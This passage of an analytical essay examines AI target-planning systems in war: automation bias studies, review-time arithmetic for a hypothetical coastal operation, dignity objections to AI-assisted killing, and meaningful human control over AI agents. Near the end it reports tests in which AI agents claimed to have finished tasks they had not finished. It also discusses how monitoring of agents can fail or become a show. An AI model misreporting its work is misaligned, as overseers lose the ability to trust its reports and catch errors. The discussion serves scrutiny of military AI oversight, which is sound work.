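### How far the results apply to officers

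Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could work out the answer from the picture, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all AI-advised rounds and the public in 9.0 percent. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested.

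The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests that this figure includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so the true rate of distrust of algorithms may be far lower.

This is encouraging evidence about training, but it does not isolate the effect of training, because the cadets volunteered and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets also judged ten aircraft, not hundreds of targets a day. The study could not test whether people overlook a danger when the software gives no warning, which is closer to what may have happened in Minab.

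Advice also affects how officers weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share was almost the same for the robot and the human. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again. An approver who follows an AI's view of proportionality might therefore have followed a human colleague's just as readily. In practice, though, one AI planner can give the same advice to every reviewer, unlike a human colleague.

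Experience in the actual job helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but its protection can be limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. They made these errors even though they could examine the mammograms themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The people who approve missions may therefore scrutinize a good AI planner less than a mediocre one.

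Studies of more senior officers are scarce. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI, but did not examine whether they catch its mistakes. The experiments with the public probably show the direction of the problem correctly, but their rates should not be used to assess trained officers, who may do much better than the public, but perhaps only where they can check an answer.

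### Review time in the coastal operation

Suppose twelve officers review targets in the coastal operation for ten hours a day over three days. Their combined 360 hours allow 36 minutes per target for the plan with 600 targets and 6 minutes per target for the plan with 3,600. Suppose also that a tenth of the planner's nominations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong ones at the slower pace and 30 percent at the faster pace. These three rates are illustrative and do not come from any study.

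| | 600 targets | 3,600 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per target | 36 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Wrong nominations (10 percent assumed) | 60 | 360 |
| Wrong nominations caught (80 and 30 percent assumed) | 48 | 108 |
| Wrong targets approved | 12 | 252 |
| Rejection rate, if officers reject no correct targets | 8 percent | 3 percent |

The larger plan has six times as many targets but produces twenty-one times as many wrong approvals. If the officers still caught 80 percent of the wrong targets at the faster pace, they would approve 72. They approve the other 180 because they have less time for each target. The planner's forecasts of 30 and 180 civilian deaths would not include deaths at the wrongly approved targets unless the calculations allowed for the planner's errors.

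An assessor could check the records for a rejection rate that falls from 8 percent in the smaller plan to 3 percent in the larger one, although the planner is no more accurate. If a second team properly checked 100 randomly chosen approved targets from each plan, it would expect to find about two wrong targets in the smaller plan's sample and seven in the larger plan's. That difference would be strong evidence of poor review if it held up in a larger sample.

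Actual review conditions would probably be worse than these averages. Officers have to approve a target before a crew strikes it, so they cannot spread the first night's reviews over three days. If each target needs two independent reviews, the averages fall to 18 minutes and 3 minutes per review. Ten-hour days would also tire the reviewers. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that, in an experiment on spotting undersea threats, tired participants with an automatic aid detected threats about as well as before but became more confident in their false alarms.

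To keep 36 minutes per target for the larger plan, the commander would have needed 72 reviewers, or eighteen days with twelve. He had neither, so his choice of plan limited the quality of every later approval before any officer opened a file. (Whether he controlled the plan as a whole is a separate matter.)

The four conditions give different results for different targets. An officer who had six minutes for the missile depot, opened recent images of it and could delete it from the list may well have made a real decision that the building was a depot. Six minutes was also enough to identify the road junction, but the reason for bombing it was only in the planner's log. Without opening the log, he could decide that a crew would hit the right junction, but not whether there was good reason to hit it.

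### When software catches human mistakes

Human review can also fail without AI, and software may be the better check. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected it. Clinicians interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* said AI sometimes finds a cancer that several doctors would have missed, but one also described colleagues who simply accept what it points to.

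A program could compare old and new images of all 3,600 coastal targets overnight and flag every building with a new fence or playground, which twelve officers could not do in six minutes per target. It would need different data from the planner's, because checking against the same six-year-old census would repeat the errors. It would also be safest if the program could flag or remove targets but not add or clear them. Wrongly trusting a warning leaves a military target unstruck, but wrongly trusting a nomination may kill people who were never lawful targets.

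Suppose such a program removed half of the 360 wrong nominations before the officers saw the list. If they still caught 30 percent of the rest, 126 wrong targets would pass instead of 252. The officers might relax because they expected the software to find the mistakes, as some Central Command staff reportedly did with Maven. If they then caught only 10 percent, 162 would pass, which is still fewer than 252. The program would therefore be worth having, though the smaller plan with slower review would let far fewer through.

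The gain in accuracy matters a great deal to anyone living in a wrongly listed building. But it does not give the officers more time or help them understand why a target is on the list, so an assessor should record the review's accuracy separately from whether the approvals were real decisions.

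## Applying the dignity objection when a human fires

The dignity objection holds that a machine's decision to kill wrongs even a lawful target. Better checks can reduce mistaken killings but do not answer this objection, so its clearest test is a killing in which nobody made a mistake.

Opponents of autonomous weapons have reason to want an argument like the dignity objection. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) separates objections that depend on what the technology can do from those that do not. As machines improve, opponents rely more on objections that no improvement would answer. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* adds that opposing these weapons only because they endanger civilians implies that using them against soldiers is acceptable.

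*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, finds two claims in the debate about dignity: that nobody may reduce a person to an object of calculation, and that decisions affecting fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation. Neither claim depends on who fires, so both might apply even when human crews release every missile.

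### Four ways to kill the same man

Suppose a soldier in the coastal district commands a launch truck, which makes him a lawful target. At midnight he is driving alone on an empty road, and a missile kills him. The decision could have come about in four ways:

- Human search: an analyst studies intercepted calls and drone video for several days and works out what the man does. An officer weighs the evidence and orders the strike, and a crew fires.
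- Full review: the planner nominates the man because of his phone calls. An officer spends a day checking evidence that did not come from the planner, considers whether the strike is necessary and orders it. A crew fires.
- Quick approval: the planner nominates the man. An officer sees a name and a score and approves the strike in ten seconds, and a crew fires.
- Autonomous attack: the analyst and the officer do everything they did in the human search, but the officer then sends an armed drone. It looks for the man, recognizes him and fires without any further human act.

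A rule about autonomous weapons could apply only to the autonomous attack. The Pentagon's directive might not treat even the drone in that attack as autonomous, because an officer selected the target.

### A human must deliberate

Most versions of the dignity objection have the same form:

1. Killing a person respects his dignity only if a certain condition holds.
2. The condition did not hold in this killing.
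3. So the killing wronged him, even though he was a lawful target.

Versions of the dignity objection differ in what they require of a killing. Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro require that a human has deliberated about it. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) sets out both men's arguments. Heyns thought that even a weapon that followed the law as well as a human would kill arbitrarily if no human had deliberated. Its target would also have no chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity.

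Asaro argued that the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, need interpretation. For example, under Red Cross guidance, civilians lose their protection only if their acts are harmful enough, cause the harm directly and are designed to help one side against the other. Someone has to decide what "directly" means for a farmer who sold fuel to a launch crew. Asaro concluded that taking a life requires informed and considered human judgment.

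The human search and the full review meet this condition. In the full review, software found the man, but the officer could still have discovered that he had deserted, or decided to spare him. The quick approval does not meet it, because no human considered anything about the man. In the autonomous attack, humans did all of this before the drone took off. The deliberation version is therefore a stronger objection to the quick approval than to the autonomous attack, whereas a weapon-centered rule would forbid the autonomous attack and allow the quick approval.

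This reversal may not hold if the drone searches for six hours, because the man may surrender or pick up a passenger after the officer has made his judgment. A crew watching the road might notice the change. The reversal also depends on the officer having chosen this particular man. If he sends the drone to find any launch commander in the district, nobody has deliberated about the man it kills, and the autonomous attack is no better than the quick approval.

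### The killer must recognize the person killed

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that respecting a target's dignity requires a relationship between the killer and the person killed. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's claim that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject". For Sparrow, soldiers meet this demand when they apply the rule of distinction, because asking whether someone is a fighter acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon decides to attack, this relationship is missing, and in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

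Sparrow noticed that the dignity objection treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, what matters is the relationship between the target and the officer who launches it. That officer may not know whom the robot will kill, but the same is true of an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away. So the strongest form of the objection works only if the machine itself does the killing. The title of Haiden (2025), *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, implies a similar limit. If the wrong is that a non-conscious thing attacks a conscious being, it seems to be absent when a human fires.

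The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that humans still respect the people affected to the extent that they decide to kill or act on a decision support system's output. This is plausible for the full review, but merely acting on an output is too low a standard. In the quick approval, the officer acted on the planner's output without asking whether the man was a fighter, and Sparrow thinks a soldier shows respect by asking that question. Nagel's condition can therefore fail even when a human fires. In the autonomous attack, the officer did ask, so the relationship exists if the drone is a tool.

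Sparrow also had a weaker argument that does not require the robot to be the killer. He argued that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect, as it does with the treatment of corpses. He cited a survey that had found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and inferred that most people think such killing treats its victims like vermin. This argument counts against the autonomous attack, however carefully the officer chose the target. Its implications for the quick approval are less clear, because hostility to killer robots does not show what people think of an officer who accepts a planner's list.

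*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), on public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, distinguishes systems that offer options a human can reject from systems that act without authorization. It predicts the least support for fully autonomous lethal force. If convention determines what respect requires, those requirements could change as people learn how targeting works. Sparrow has since returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, whose subtitle extends it from autonomous weapons to "autonomous military operations".

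### The killer must act for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that the killer's reasons matter. They imagined a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group. Even if he attacks only lawful targets, something seems wrong with sending him. They held that whoever chooses to kill must do so for the reasons that justify the killing. In their view a machine cannot do this, because it does not act for reasons at all. They did not consider this objection decisive, since a weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might still be the better choice.

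The man on the coastal road is a lawful target because he commands a launch truck. In the human search and the full review, the officer can order the strike for that reason. In the quick approval, the officer's reason may be that the score was high or that the commander wanted 1,200 strikes by morning. If so, he is like the racist, approving a lawful target for a reason that does not justify killing anyone. The autonomous attack is better by the dignity objection's standard, because the officer chose the man for the right reason and left only the search to the drone.

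A critic could reply that soldiers have always killed out of fear, revenge or plain obedience, and few people think that every such killing violates the victim's dignity. Purves and his co-authors answered a similar point about sociopaths in the army by distinguishing between expecting that a few will get past recruiters and adopting a policy of deploying them. The same distinction applies to the use of AI planners. One tired officer who approves a name without thinking is a familiar human failure, whereas a commander who allows only ten seconds for each name has adopted a policy of approving names without reasons.

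### A person must not be reduced to data

The campaign group Article 36 applies the objection to software that nominates targets. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* warns that such systems may treat people en masse "as objects to be processed" and label them for violence. It calls on states to stop using AI target recommendations until there are rules for them, and says people should have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems.

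This argument has a strict and a moderate reading. On the strict reading, an AI system violates a person's dignity whenever it nominates him for attack based on his data. Even the full review, with its day of careful checking, wrongs the man because the planner has already turned him into a score. On the moderate reading, AI must not be the primary basis for a decision to kill, a limit that Article 36 also proposes. The quick approval breaks this limit, but the full review does not.

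The strict reading does not easily explain why the human search is acceptable. The analyst also used intercepted calls and drone video, and an analyst's file on the man would contain much of the same data. The best answer is probably that the planner searches far more people. An analyst usually starts with a few suspects, while the planner may have to score all 300,000 people in the district to produce a list of 400. But then the people with a complaint are mainly the other 299,600, who never come under attack. Mass surveillance may well have wronged them, but it does not follow that killing the man was wrong in a way that it would not have been if an analyst had found him.

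No AI nominated the man as a target in the autonomous attack, so the strict reading allows the attack unless one also objects to the drone comparing his face with a stored image.

### Systematic killing wears down restraint

The political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz make a different kind of argument in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). Defenders of autonomous weapons often praise them for killing without emotion. Renic and Schwarz answer that dispassionate, systematic killing has a terrible history, and that autonomous weapons repeat its moral problems. Their argument concerns a practice, so its form differs from the others:

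1. A method of killing is wrong if it makes the people it targets seem worth less and weakens the moral agency of those who kill.
2. Killing people systematically, as entries in a process, does both.
3. So the method is wrong, even when each target is lawful.

The argument can apply even when a human fires. Nadibaidze and colleagues also list the erosion of moral agency among the risks of decision support systems. An officer who approves 300 targets a night may stop thinking of them as people, even though he approves each one himself. A single quick approval or autonomous attack is unlikely to have this effect, so an assessor has to look at how many killings there are and how routine they have become. The argument also applies when people find the targets without AI, if the staff processes large numbers of them as a routine.

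The second premise is a psychological claim and needs evidence. An assessor could check whether the same officers reject fewer targets in their fourth week than in their first, or whether they stop asking for alternatives to killing. Clear evidence of such a change would show a danger to the people these officers deal with later, but not that the man on the road was wronged.

The table shows how each version applies to the four cases.

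| Version | Human search | Full review | Quick approval | Autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | No objection | No objection | Objection | Little or none, unless much can change after launch |
| Recognition | No objection | No objection | Objection, because nobody asked whether he was a fighter | Objection only if the drone counts as the killer |
| Recognition by convention | No objection | Unclear | Unclear | Objection |
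| Right reasons | No objection | No objection | Objection | Little or none |
| Data, strict reading | No objection | Objection | Objection | No objection, except perhaps to the sensor match |
| Data, moderate reading | No objection | No objection | Objection | No objection |
| Erosion of restraint | Only as a mass routine | Only as a mass routine | Objection when repeated often | Only as a mass routine |

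Real cases are harder to classify. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in a 2024 US strike in Iraq. An investigation by The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. "AI-assisted" could mean that a person fully reviewed the target or quickly approved it. If al-Rawi was not a lawful target, the first complaint is that the strike killed someone who should have been protected, and the dignity objection adds to that complaint.

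### Artillery and strikes on patterns of behavior

The most damaging objection to these conditions is that they would rule out ordinary warfare. An artillery crew shells a trench from twenty kilometers away and knows nothing about the individuals in it. Armed forces have also attacked unidentified people because their behavior matched a pattern, such as loading trucks at a weapons store. If dignity requires somebody to deliberate about each individual, these killings violate it too.

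One reply is to accept that older weapons can violate dignity too. Sparrow observes that people are already uneasy about anonymous long-range killing, and perhaps especially about landmines, so the comparison may make the older weapons look worse rather than the new ones look better. But someone who thinks artillery always violates dignity is close to pacifism, and the objection then has little to do with AI in particular.

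A better reply is to weaken the condition. Somebody responsible for the attack must know why the people there are lawful targets, but need not know who they are. An observer who watched soldiers dig the trench knows this, and the gun crew can rely on him. In the quick approval, the crew may have nobody to rely on. They relied on the officer, who relied on the planner, and no person had considered why the man was a target. Strikes on patterns of behavior meet the weaker condition if somebody has good reason to think that the pattern shows fighting, as loading a missile does but phoning a truck driver does not.

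The weaker condition also explains why speed alone isn't the problem. A soldier who shoots back at someone firing at him may decide in half a second, but he can see why the other person is a target. The officer in the quick approval would not have done much better by looking at the name and score for ten minutes. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that human oversight in AI-enabled targeting often exists in name only. If they are right, the quick approval is the most important of the four cases in practice.

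### A difference the victim cannot see

The man on the road dies in the same way in all four cases, and he never learns how anyone chose him. Sparrow discusses a form of this objection, in which defenders of autonomous weapons point out that a Hellfire missile causes the same death whether a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter fires it. He replies that the means of killing is the whole system that the officer sends, not only the missile. He also argues that mutilating a dead enemy is wrong even though the dead cannot suffer from it.

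Suppose two guilty defendants receive the same sentence, but one judge read the file and the other tossed a coin. The defendant sentenced by coin toss has grounds for complaint, even if he never finds out. The comparison is imperfect, because an enemy soldier has no right to a hearing before an attack, but it shows that the way someone reaches a decision can wrong a person even when the result is correct.

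According to Sharkey, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that autonomous weapons can violate the dignity of civilians by causing intense dread, partly because the weapons are unpredictable and hard to understand. An AI planner could cause the same dread. If people in the coastal district know that their phone calls can put them on a list, but not which calls, they have reason to fear ordinary conversations no matter who fires. This argument is about how a practice affects the living, and Sharkey notes that missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause such fear as well.

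### Whether dignity is too vague

Critics also doubt that the word "dignity" adds anything. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls dignity an essentially open concept, which lets fierce opponents agree on a text while meaning different things by the word. According to Sharkey, he also complains that people apply it to the whole human species or use it as another word for morality. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, says that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

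In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on an ICRC (Red Cross) blog, the philosopher and diplomat Ariadna Pop considers two definitions of dignity. If dignity rests on people's capacity to make their own choices, then every weapon that kills them conflicts with it, including a rifle. If dignity is a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might violate it. But then a death from a virus would violate dignity too, which Pop finds hard to believe. Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* takes dignity to include how people die. It concludes that a weapon that kills at once might be preferable to one that leaves people to die slowly and in misery, which is nearly the opposite of the usual conclusion.

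Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons and thinks they threaten dignity in several senses, but she concludes that other weapons do too and that opponents should not rely on dignity alone. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes the same difficulty more formally. Supporters of a ban have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always violates dignity.

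These criticisms are strong against the word "dignity" but much weaker against the conditions. The complaint that no human considered why this man was a target is clear enough without mentioning dignity, and an assessor can check it in the records. The four cases also suggest why nobody has found the missing property, since human consideration can be absent when a human fires and present when an autonomous weapon does. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban a class of weapons on grounds of dignity alone, but not for someone who wants to know whether a particular killing was wrong.

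### The versions that survive

The deliberation version still applies in its weaker form, and so does the recognition version once it no longer depends on the robot being the killer. Their requirements are then nearly the same: before the attack, a person has considered what makes the people there lawful targets and could have decided to spare them. The right-reasons version adds that the person must have ordered the attack because of what makes those people lawful targets. It is more convincing as a criticism of policies than of individual officers, because officers' motives are usually mixed and hard to prove.

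The strict data version probably fails as an argument about the killing, though it may support limits on surveillance. The moderate data version holds up but adds little to what the deliberation version already requires. The erosion version holds up as a warning, but it needs evidence. Recognition by convention also holds up, but it is a weak basis for judging an AI planner, since getting used to a practice does not make it respectful.

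The remaining objection is a reason against a killing, but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose a full review would take a day, and the man's crew will fire at a ferry within the hour. Ordering the strike on thin evidence could be justified if the passengers would probably die during the wait. But this justification applies only in emergencies. The coastal commander had three days and could have asked for a shorter list, so he could not use it to defend hundreds of quick approvals.

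### When the target is an object

None of these versions of the dignity objection applies to a decision to destroy an empty missile depot, an unmanned drone or a missile in flight, because these targets have no dignity. This makes the Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles, an easy case. If a list contained only such targets, an officer who approved it in seconds might break the rules on precaution, but the dignity objection would not apply.

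Many targets listed as objects have people inside. Sparrow thinks the case for autonomous targeting is strongest against warships, tanks, self-propelled artillery and aircraft, because a machine can recognize them more reliably than it can recognize fighters in a crowd. Nearly all of these have crews, as do the launch trucks in the coastal district. Reliable identification addresses the worry about mistakes, but the crews have the same claim to consideration as the man on the road.

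Civilians near an object are harder to fit in. Nobody aimed at the roughly 180 civilians in the planner's forecast for the larger plan. Nagel's condition covers what one does to people intentionally, so it may not protect them. The deliberation version can be extended to them, because somebody should at least decide that destroying a fuel station is worth the expected deaths. The planner instead applied its copied limit of five deaths per strike. Birnbacher thinks that civilians have the best claim that a weapon violates their dignity, since soldiers know what war involves and can sometimes opt out. (Deaths that follow days later, when nobody targeted anyone, raise a further question.)

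A commander could use this distinction to save time. If the larger plan listed 400 people and 3,200 objects, the twelve officers could spend 54 minutes on each person by not reviewing the objects. That would be a serious mistake, because someone first has to establish that an object is empty. The building in Minab, for example, was on the list as a naval facility.

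## Judging whether humans control a plan or only its strikes

The twelve officers in the coastal operation could delete any of the 3,600 targets, but they could not change the aim, set a limit on total deaths or extend the three-day deadline. The commander could have done all of this, but he only chose between two finished plans. Whether humans had meaningful control of the operation depends partly on what that control is supposed to achieve.

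### What control is for

People who call for meaningful human control seldom say why they want it, as Davidovic complained in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023). She argued that different purposes require humans at different points.

If the purpose is safety, humans belong wherever tests show that they reduce mistakes. When missiles are approaching a ship, a person may be too slow to help with each shot and may be more useful deciding only when to switch the defenses on. In the coastal operation, one analyst could have improved the forecasts for every strike by replacing the six-year-old census, which no officer reviewing single targets could have done.

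Others want humans in control because states wrote the laws of war for humans to apply. The UN expert group's draft of December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that attacks comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. People would have to apply these rules at several points, verifying the depot before it goes on the list and calling off the attack if a bus stops beside it.

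Responsibility allows more choice in assigning control. Davidovic thought that even an arbitrary assignment might be enough if it was clear, but the person given control would probably need to know enough to form a justified belief about what the system would do. She distinguished responsibility from accountability, which may require only an explanation of why the system chose one option over another. The coastal planner's log could provide that explanation for its choice of road junctions without making anyone responsible for the choice.

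Davidovic wrote that most accounts of dignity require a human to be the last link in the kill chain. That requirement is too narrow if respect requires someone to have considered why the target was lawful, because a person can do that a day before the attack. She also mentioned institutions that want only the appearance of control, to keep the public's trust. An approval screen could create that appearance without affecting who is killed.

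### Two conditions for control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential philosophical account of such control. It starts from a theory of free will on which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons. A man with a severe fear of open spaces lacks this control if his phobia keeps him indoors even when he sees every reason to run outside and help an injured stranger. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from one person's mind to people and machines working together, and arrived at two conditions for control.

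The first condition is tracking, which a system meets if its behavior would change when the relevant facts or the relevant human reasons changed. The system would detect children at a target if there were any, and would not report any if there were none. It would also have to act on what the responsible humans think about children at a target, for instance by holding fire.

A system can produce correct results while relying on the wrong features. In one well-known experiment, software learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A planning system could likewise identify launch trucks by the warehouses they tend to park beside, and then list a baker's van parked beside a warehouse as a launch truck.

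The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Control fails if these two kinds of understanding belong to different people. For example, programmers may know a system's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the system. Something similar may have happened before the Minab strike. Palantir said that finding flaws in the underlying data was not its job, while some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to find them.

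Neither condition guarantees a good outcome. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* disputes such readings and argues that a system must respond to reasons that really count for or against an action, whatever its users want. An assessor can avoid the dispute by recording separately whether humans controlled the operation and whether they acted lawfully.

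### One strike and the whole plan

The strike on the missile depot could meet both conditions. If a clinic had moved into the building, the officer could have seen it in recent images and deleted the target. He understood what he was approving and knew he would have to answer for it.

The strike on the road junction is a mixed case because the officer could respond to a bus at the junction, but not to a change in the military reason for bombing it. If the launch trucks had switched to another road, the attack would have lost its purpose, and he would not have learned this from the file he normally saw.

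A whole plan has to respond to broader reasons than a single strike does. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) distinguishes reasons by how close they are to a particular act. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and still ignore its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an agent's steps can each respond to reasons that its overall course neglects. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI secretary that declines meetings for a professor. Each refusal makes sense, because the hour is taken or the topic is minor, but over a week the agent has mostly turned away students, whom the professor considers it her duty to supervise.

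Suppose forty of the coastal road junctions lie on the only three routes to the district's hospital. Each file shows an empty crossroads and a forecast of fewer than five deaths. An officer with excellent images and plenty of time might approve all forty strikes, and the plan would still cut off the hospital against the commander's wishes.

An assessor can test whether a plan tracks the commander's reasons by running the planner again with the same data and one change to the order. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the test needs many runs. If the new order limits total civilian deaths to 60, and 19 of 20 new plans stay within that number, the planner responds well to that limit. If a second order says that ambulances must be able to reach the hospital, and only 8 of 20 plans leave a route open, the planner does not respond reliably to that reason. The test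 is possible only if someone has kept the data and the exact version of the model.

The larger coastal plan probably fails the tracing condition. The commander accepted responsibility for the operation but did not know that the planner had copied its limit of five deaths per strike from old settings. The developers may have known that the planner copies settings this way, but they knew nothing about this operation. Official procedures can require commanders to understand such systems, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that this requirement does not ensure that commanders understand them.

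Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also discuss an older model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into planning the trip, maneuvering through traffic, and steering and braking. They warn that if a response to any of these levels counted as control, people could seem to be in control while "holding very loose reins". In the coastal operation, humans acted at the top level, where the commander wrote a one-sentence order, and at the bottom level, where officers approved targets and crews released weapons. The planner did most of the work between those levels.

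### Davidovic's argument against some agents

In April 2026, Davidovic published an argument about that middle part of the work. It concerns agents that run on language models and starts from four of their features.

- **Initiative:** the agent decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a human. If shade from trees once changed the apparent color of an enemy vehicle, it may accept a less certain match next time, or send another sensor, without consulting anyone.
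- **Interpretation:** the agent works out what reports and orders mean. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports a "small convoy", it may treat the mismatch as important or ignore it.
- **Subgoals:** told to keep control of the air over a sector, the agent divides the task into reconnaissance, spotting threats and intercepting them. It reorders these when a new aircraft appears on radar, and in doing so it reshapes what the commander intended.
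- **Memory:** the agent may rate a quiet area as dangerous because similar radar signals once came before an ambush. Two situations that look identical to an officer can therefore get different treatment, and he may be unable to tell whether the agent knew more than he did or made a mistake.

Her argument can then run in five steps:

1. Any acceptable use of AI in killing must leave human judgment as a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome.
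2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely explain and justify why a crew strikes one target and not another.
3. When agents with these features do that work, they take over morally important choices, along with the task of forming sound beliefs on which to base them.
4. Human judgment then no longer does the explaining or justifying in that part of the kill chain, even if a human approves the strike.
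5. So armed forces cannot use such agents there in an acceptable way.

Davidovic limits this conclusion to a subset of agents, particularly those used for data fusion and battle management where people may die, and to "current and foreseeable conditions". Other agents may remain compatible with human control. She also accepts that human involvement can reduce some risks, such as an attack drone misidentifying an object. The conclusion assumes that ethical use requires human judgment.

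Davidovic supports the first step by pointing to wide agreement among governments and scholars, but they agree on little more than the wording. Someone who wants human control only for safety could reject this step if tests showed that agents made fewer mistakes than analysts. Davidovic herself wrote in a 2023 article that tests should determine where humans belong when safety is the aim. The first step is much more convincing to people who care about responsibility or dignity.

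### Human staffs and older software

The objection that staffs have always prepared the lists also applies here. If officers do not really judge when they reason about evidence someone else selected, then commanders with human staffs do not really judge either.

Davidovic's argument holds up under this comparison because it requires human judgment, but not necessarily the commander's. If an analyst selects the evidence, that person's judgment explains why the depot is on the list, but if an AI agent selects it, there may be no human judgment that does. Her condition is still weaker than requiring control by the person in charge. An operation could meet it even if the commander understood almost nothing about the plan, as long as somebody on his staff understood it.

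Baum and colleagues add that delegating to people is different because employees absorb an organization's values through training and daily work, and a manager can correct a misunderstanding by talking to them. Talking to an AI agent may not change how it behaves afterwards.

Older AI is a harder case for Davidovic. She contrasts agents with earlier software, whose goals people set in advance. That description fits a perimeter alarm much better than a program that has learned to score people from their phone records. Such a program also determines whom an officer sees, and its developers may not be able to explain a particular score, so her argument may apply to it as well. Alternatively, people's choice of data and threshold may be enough to keep human judgment in the explanation, but then similar choices might be enough for some agents.

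### Judgment before deployment

Davidovic considers the objection that people exercise their judgment earlier, when they design and test an agent. She replies that humans need not decide at every step, but if an agent keeps revising its subgoals, human judgment can become too remote from the result to sufficiently explain it.

The standard in this reply is stricter than her argument needs. One person's intentions can fully explain hardly any outcome in war, and the first step of the argument requires only that human judgment be a key part of the explanation. The commander's choice of the larger plan is a key part of the explanation for the scale of the bombing, but hardly for the bombing of a particular phone mast.

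A similar dispute exists about autonomous weapons. Asaro insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to be so close to the attack in time or space, but they object that he assumed present procedures would also work for future weapons.

Baum and colleagues make the most detailed case for control in advance, though they do not write about war. Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes its purposes, the boundaries of what it may do, the values it must weigh and the events that require it to return control to a human. Afterwards that person reviews the agent's whole course of action, not just single steps, and revises the instructions for the next round. *Meaningful human command* (2023) similarly explores directives that people prepare before they deploy autonomous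 weapons.

The coastal commander could have written such instructions, giving the purpose as stopping the launches without isolating the district. They would have barred the planner from adding a new kind of target without his consent and required it to give weight to hospital access. They would also have required it to stop and ask him if the list grew beyond 700 targets or the forecast rose above 40 deaths. The last rule alone would have brought the road junctions to his attention on the first evening.

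But the method improves through repetition, and in war the first round may kill people. Simulations can reveal some mistakes beforehand, but only in situations that somebody thinks to simulate. Reviewers cannot rely on the agent's own reports. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. They acknowledge that written instructions and regular reviews can end up being done only for show. They also restrict their account to agents with a single person in charge, an arrangement that is rare in a military headquarters.

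They also conclude that organizations should postpone high-risk uses if current technology cannot meet their conditions. So they and Davidovic might reject the same planner today. They disagree mainly about whether careful preparation could in principle keep an agent under human control.

### Monitoring and final approval

Another objection is that people can monitor the agents as they work. Davidovic answers that agents process too much, too fast and too unpredictably for this, so any human monitor would need help from another AI system, which would also have to interpret information. The human would then be checking whether the agents perform as expected rather than whether this fuel station supplies the launch crews. She leaves open whether this indirect oversight could be enough.

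Her point about speed is convincing for a system that has to combine live sensor data within seconds. It is weaker for the coastal planner, which took an evening to plan a three-day operation. The planner could have paused after each round so that an officer could read what had changed and why.

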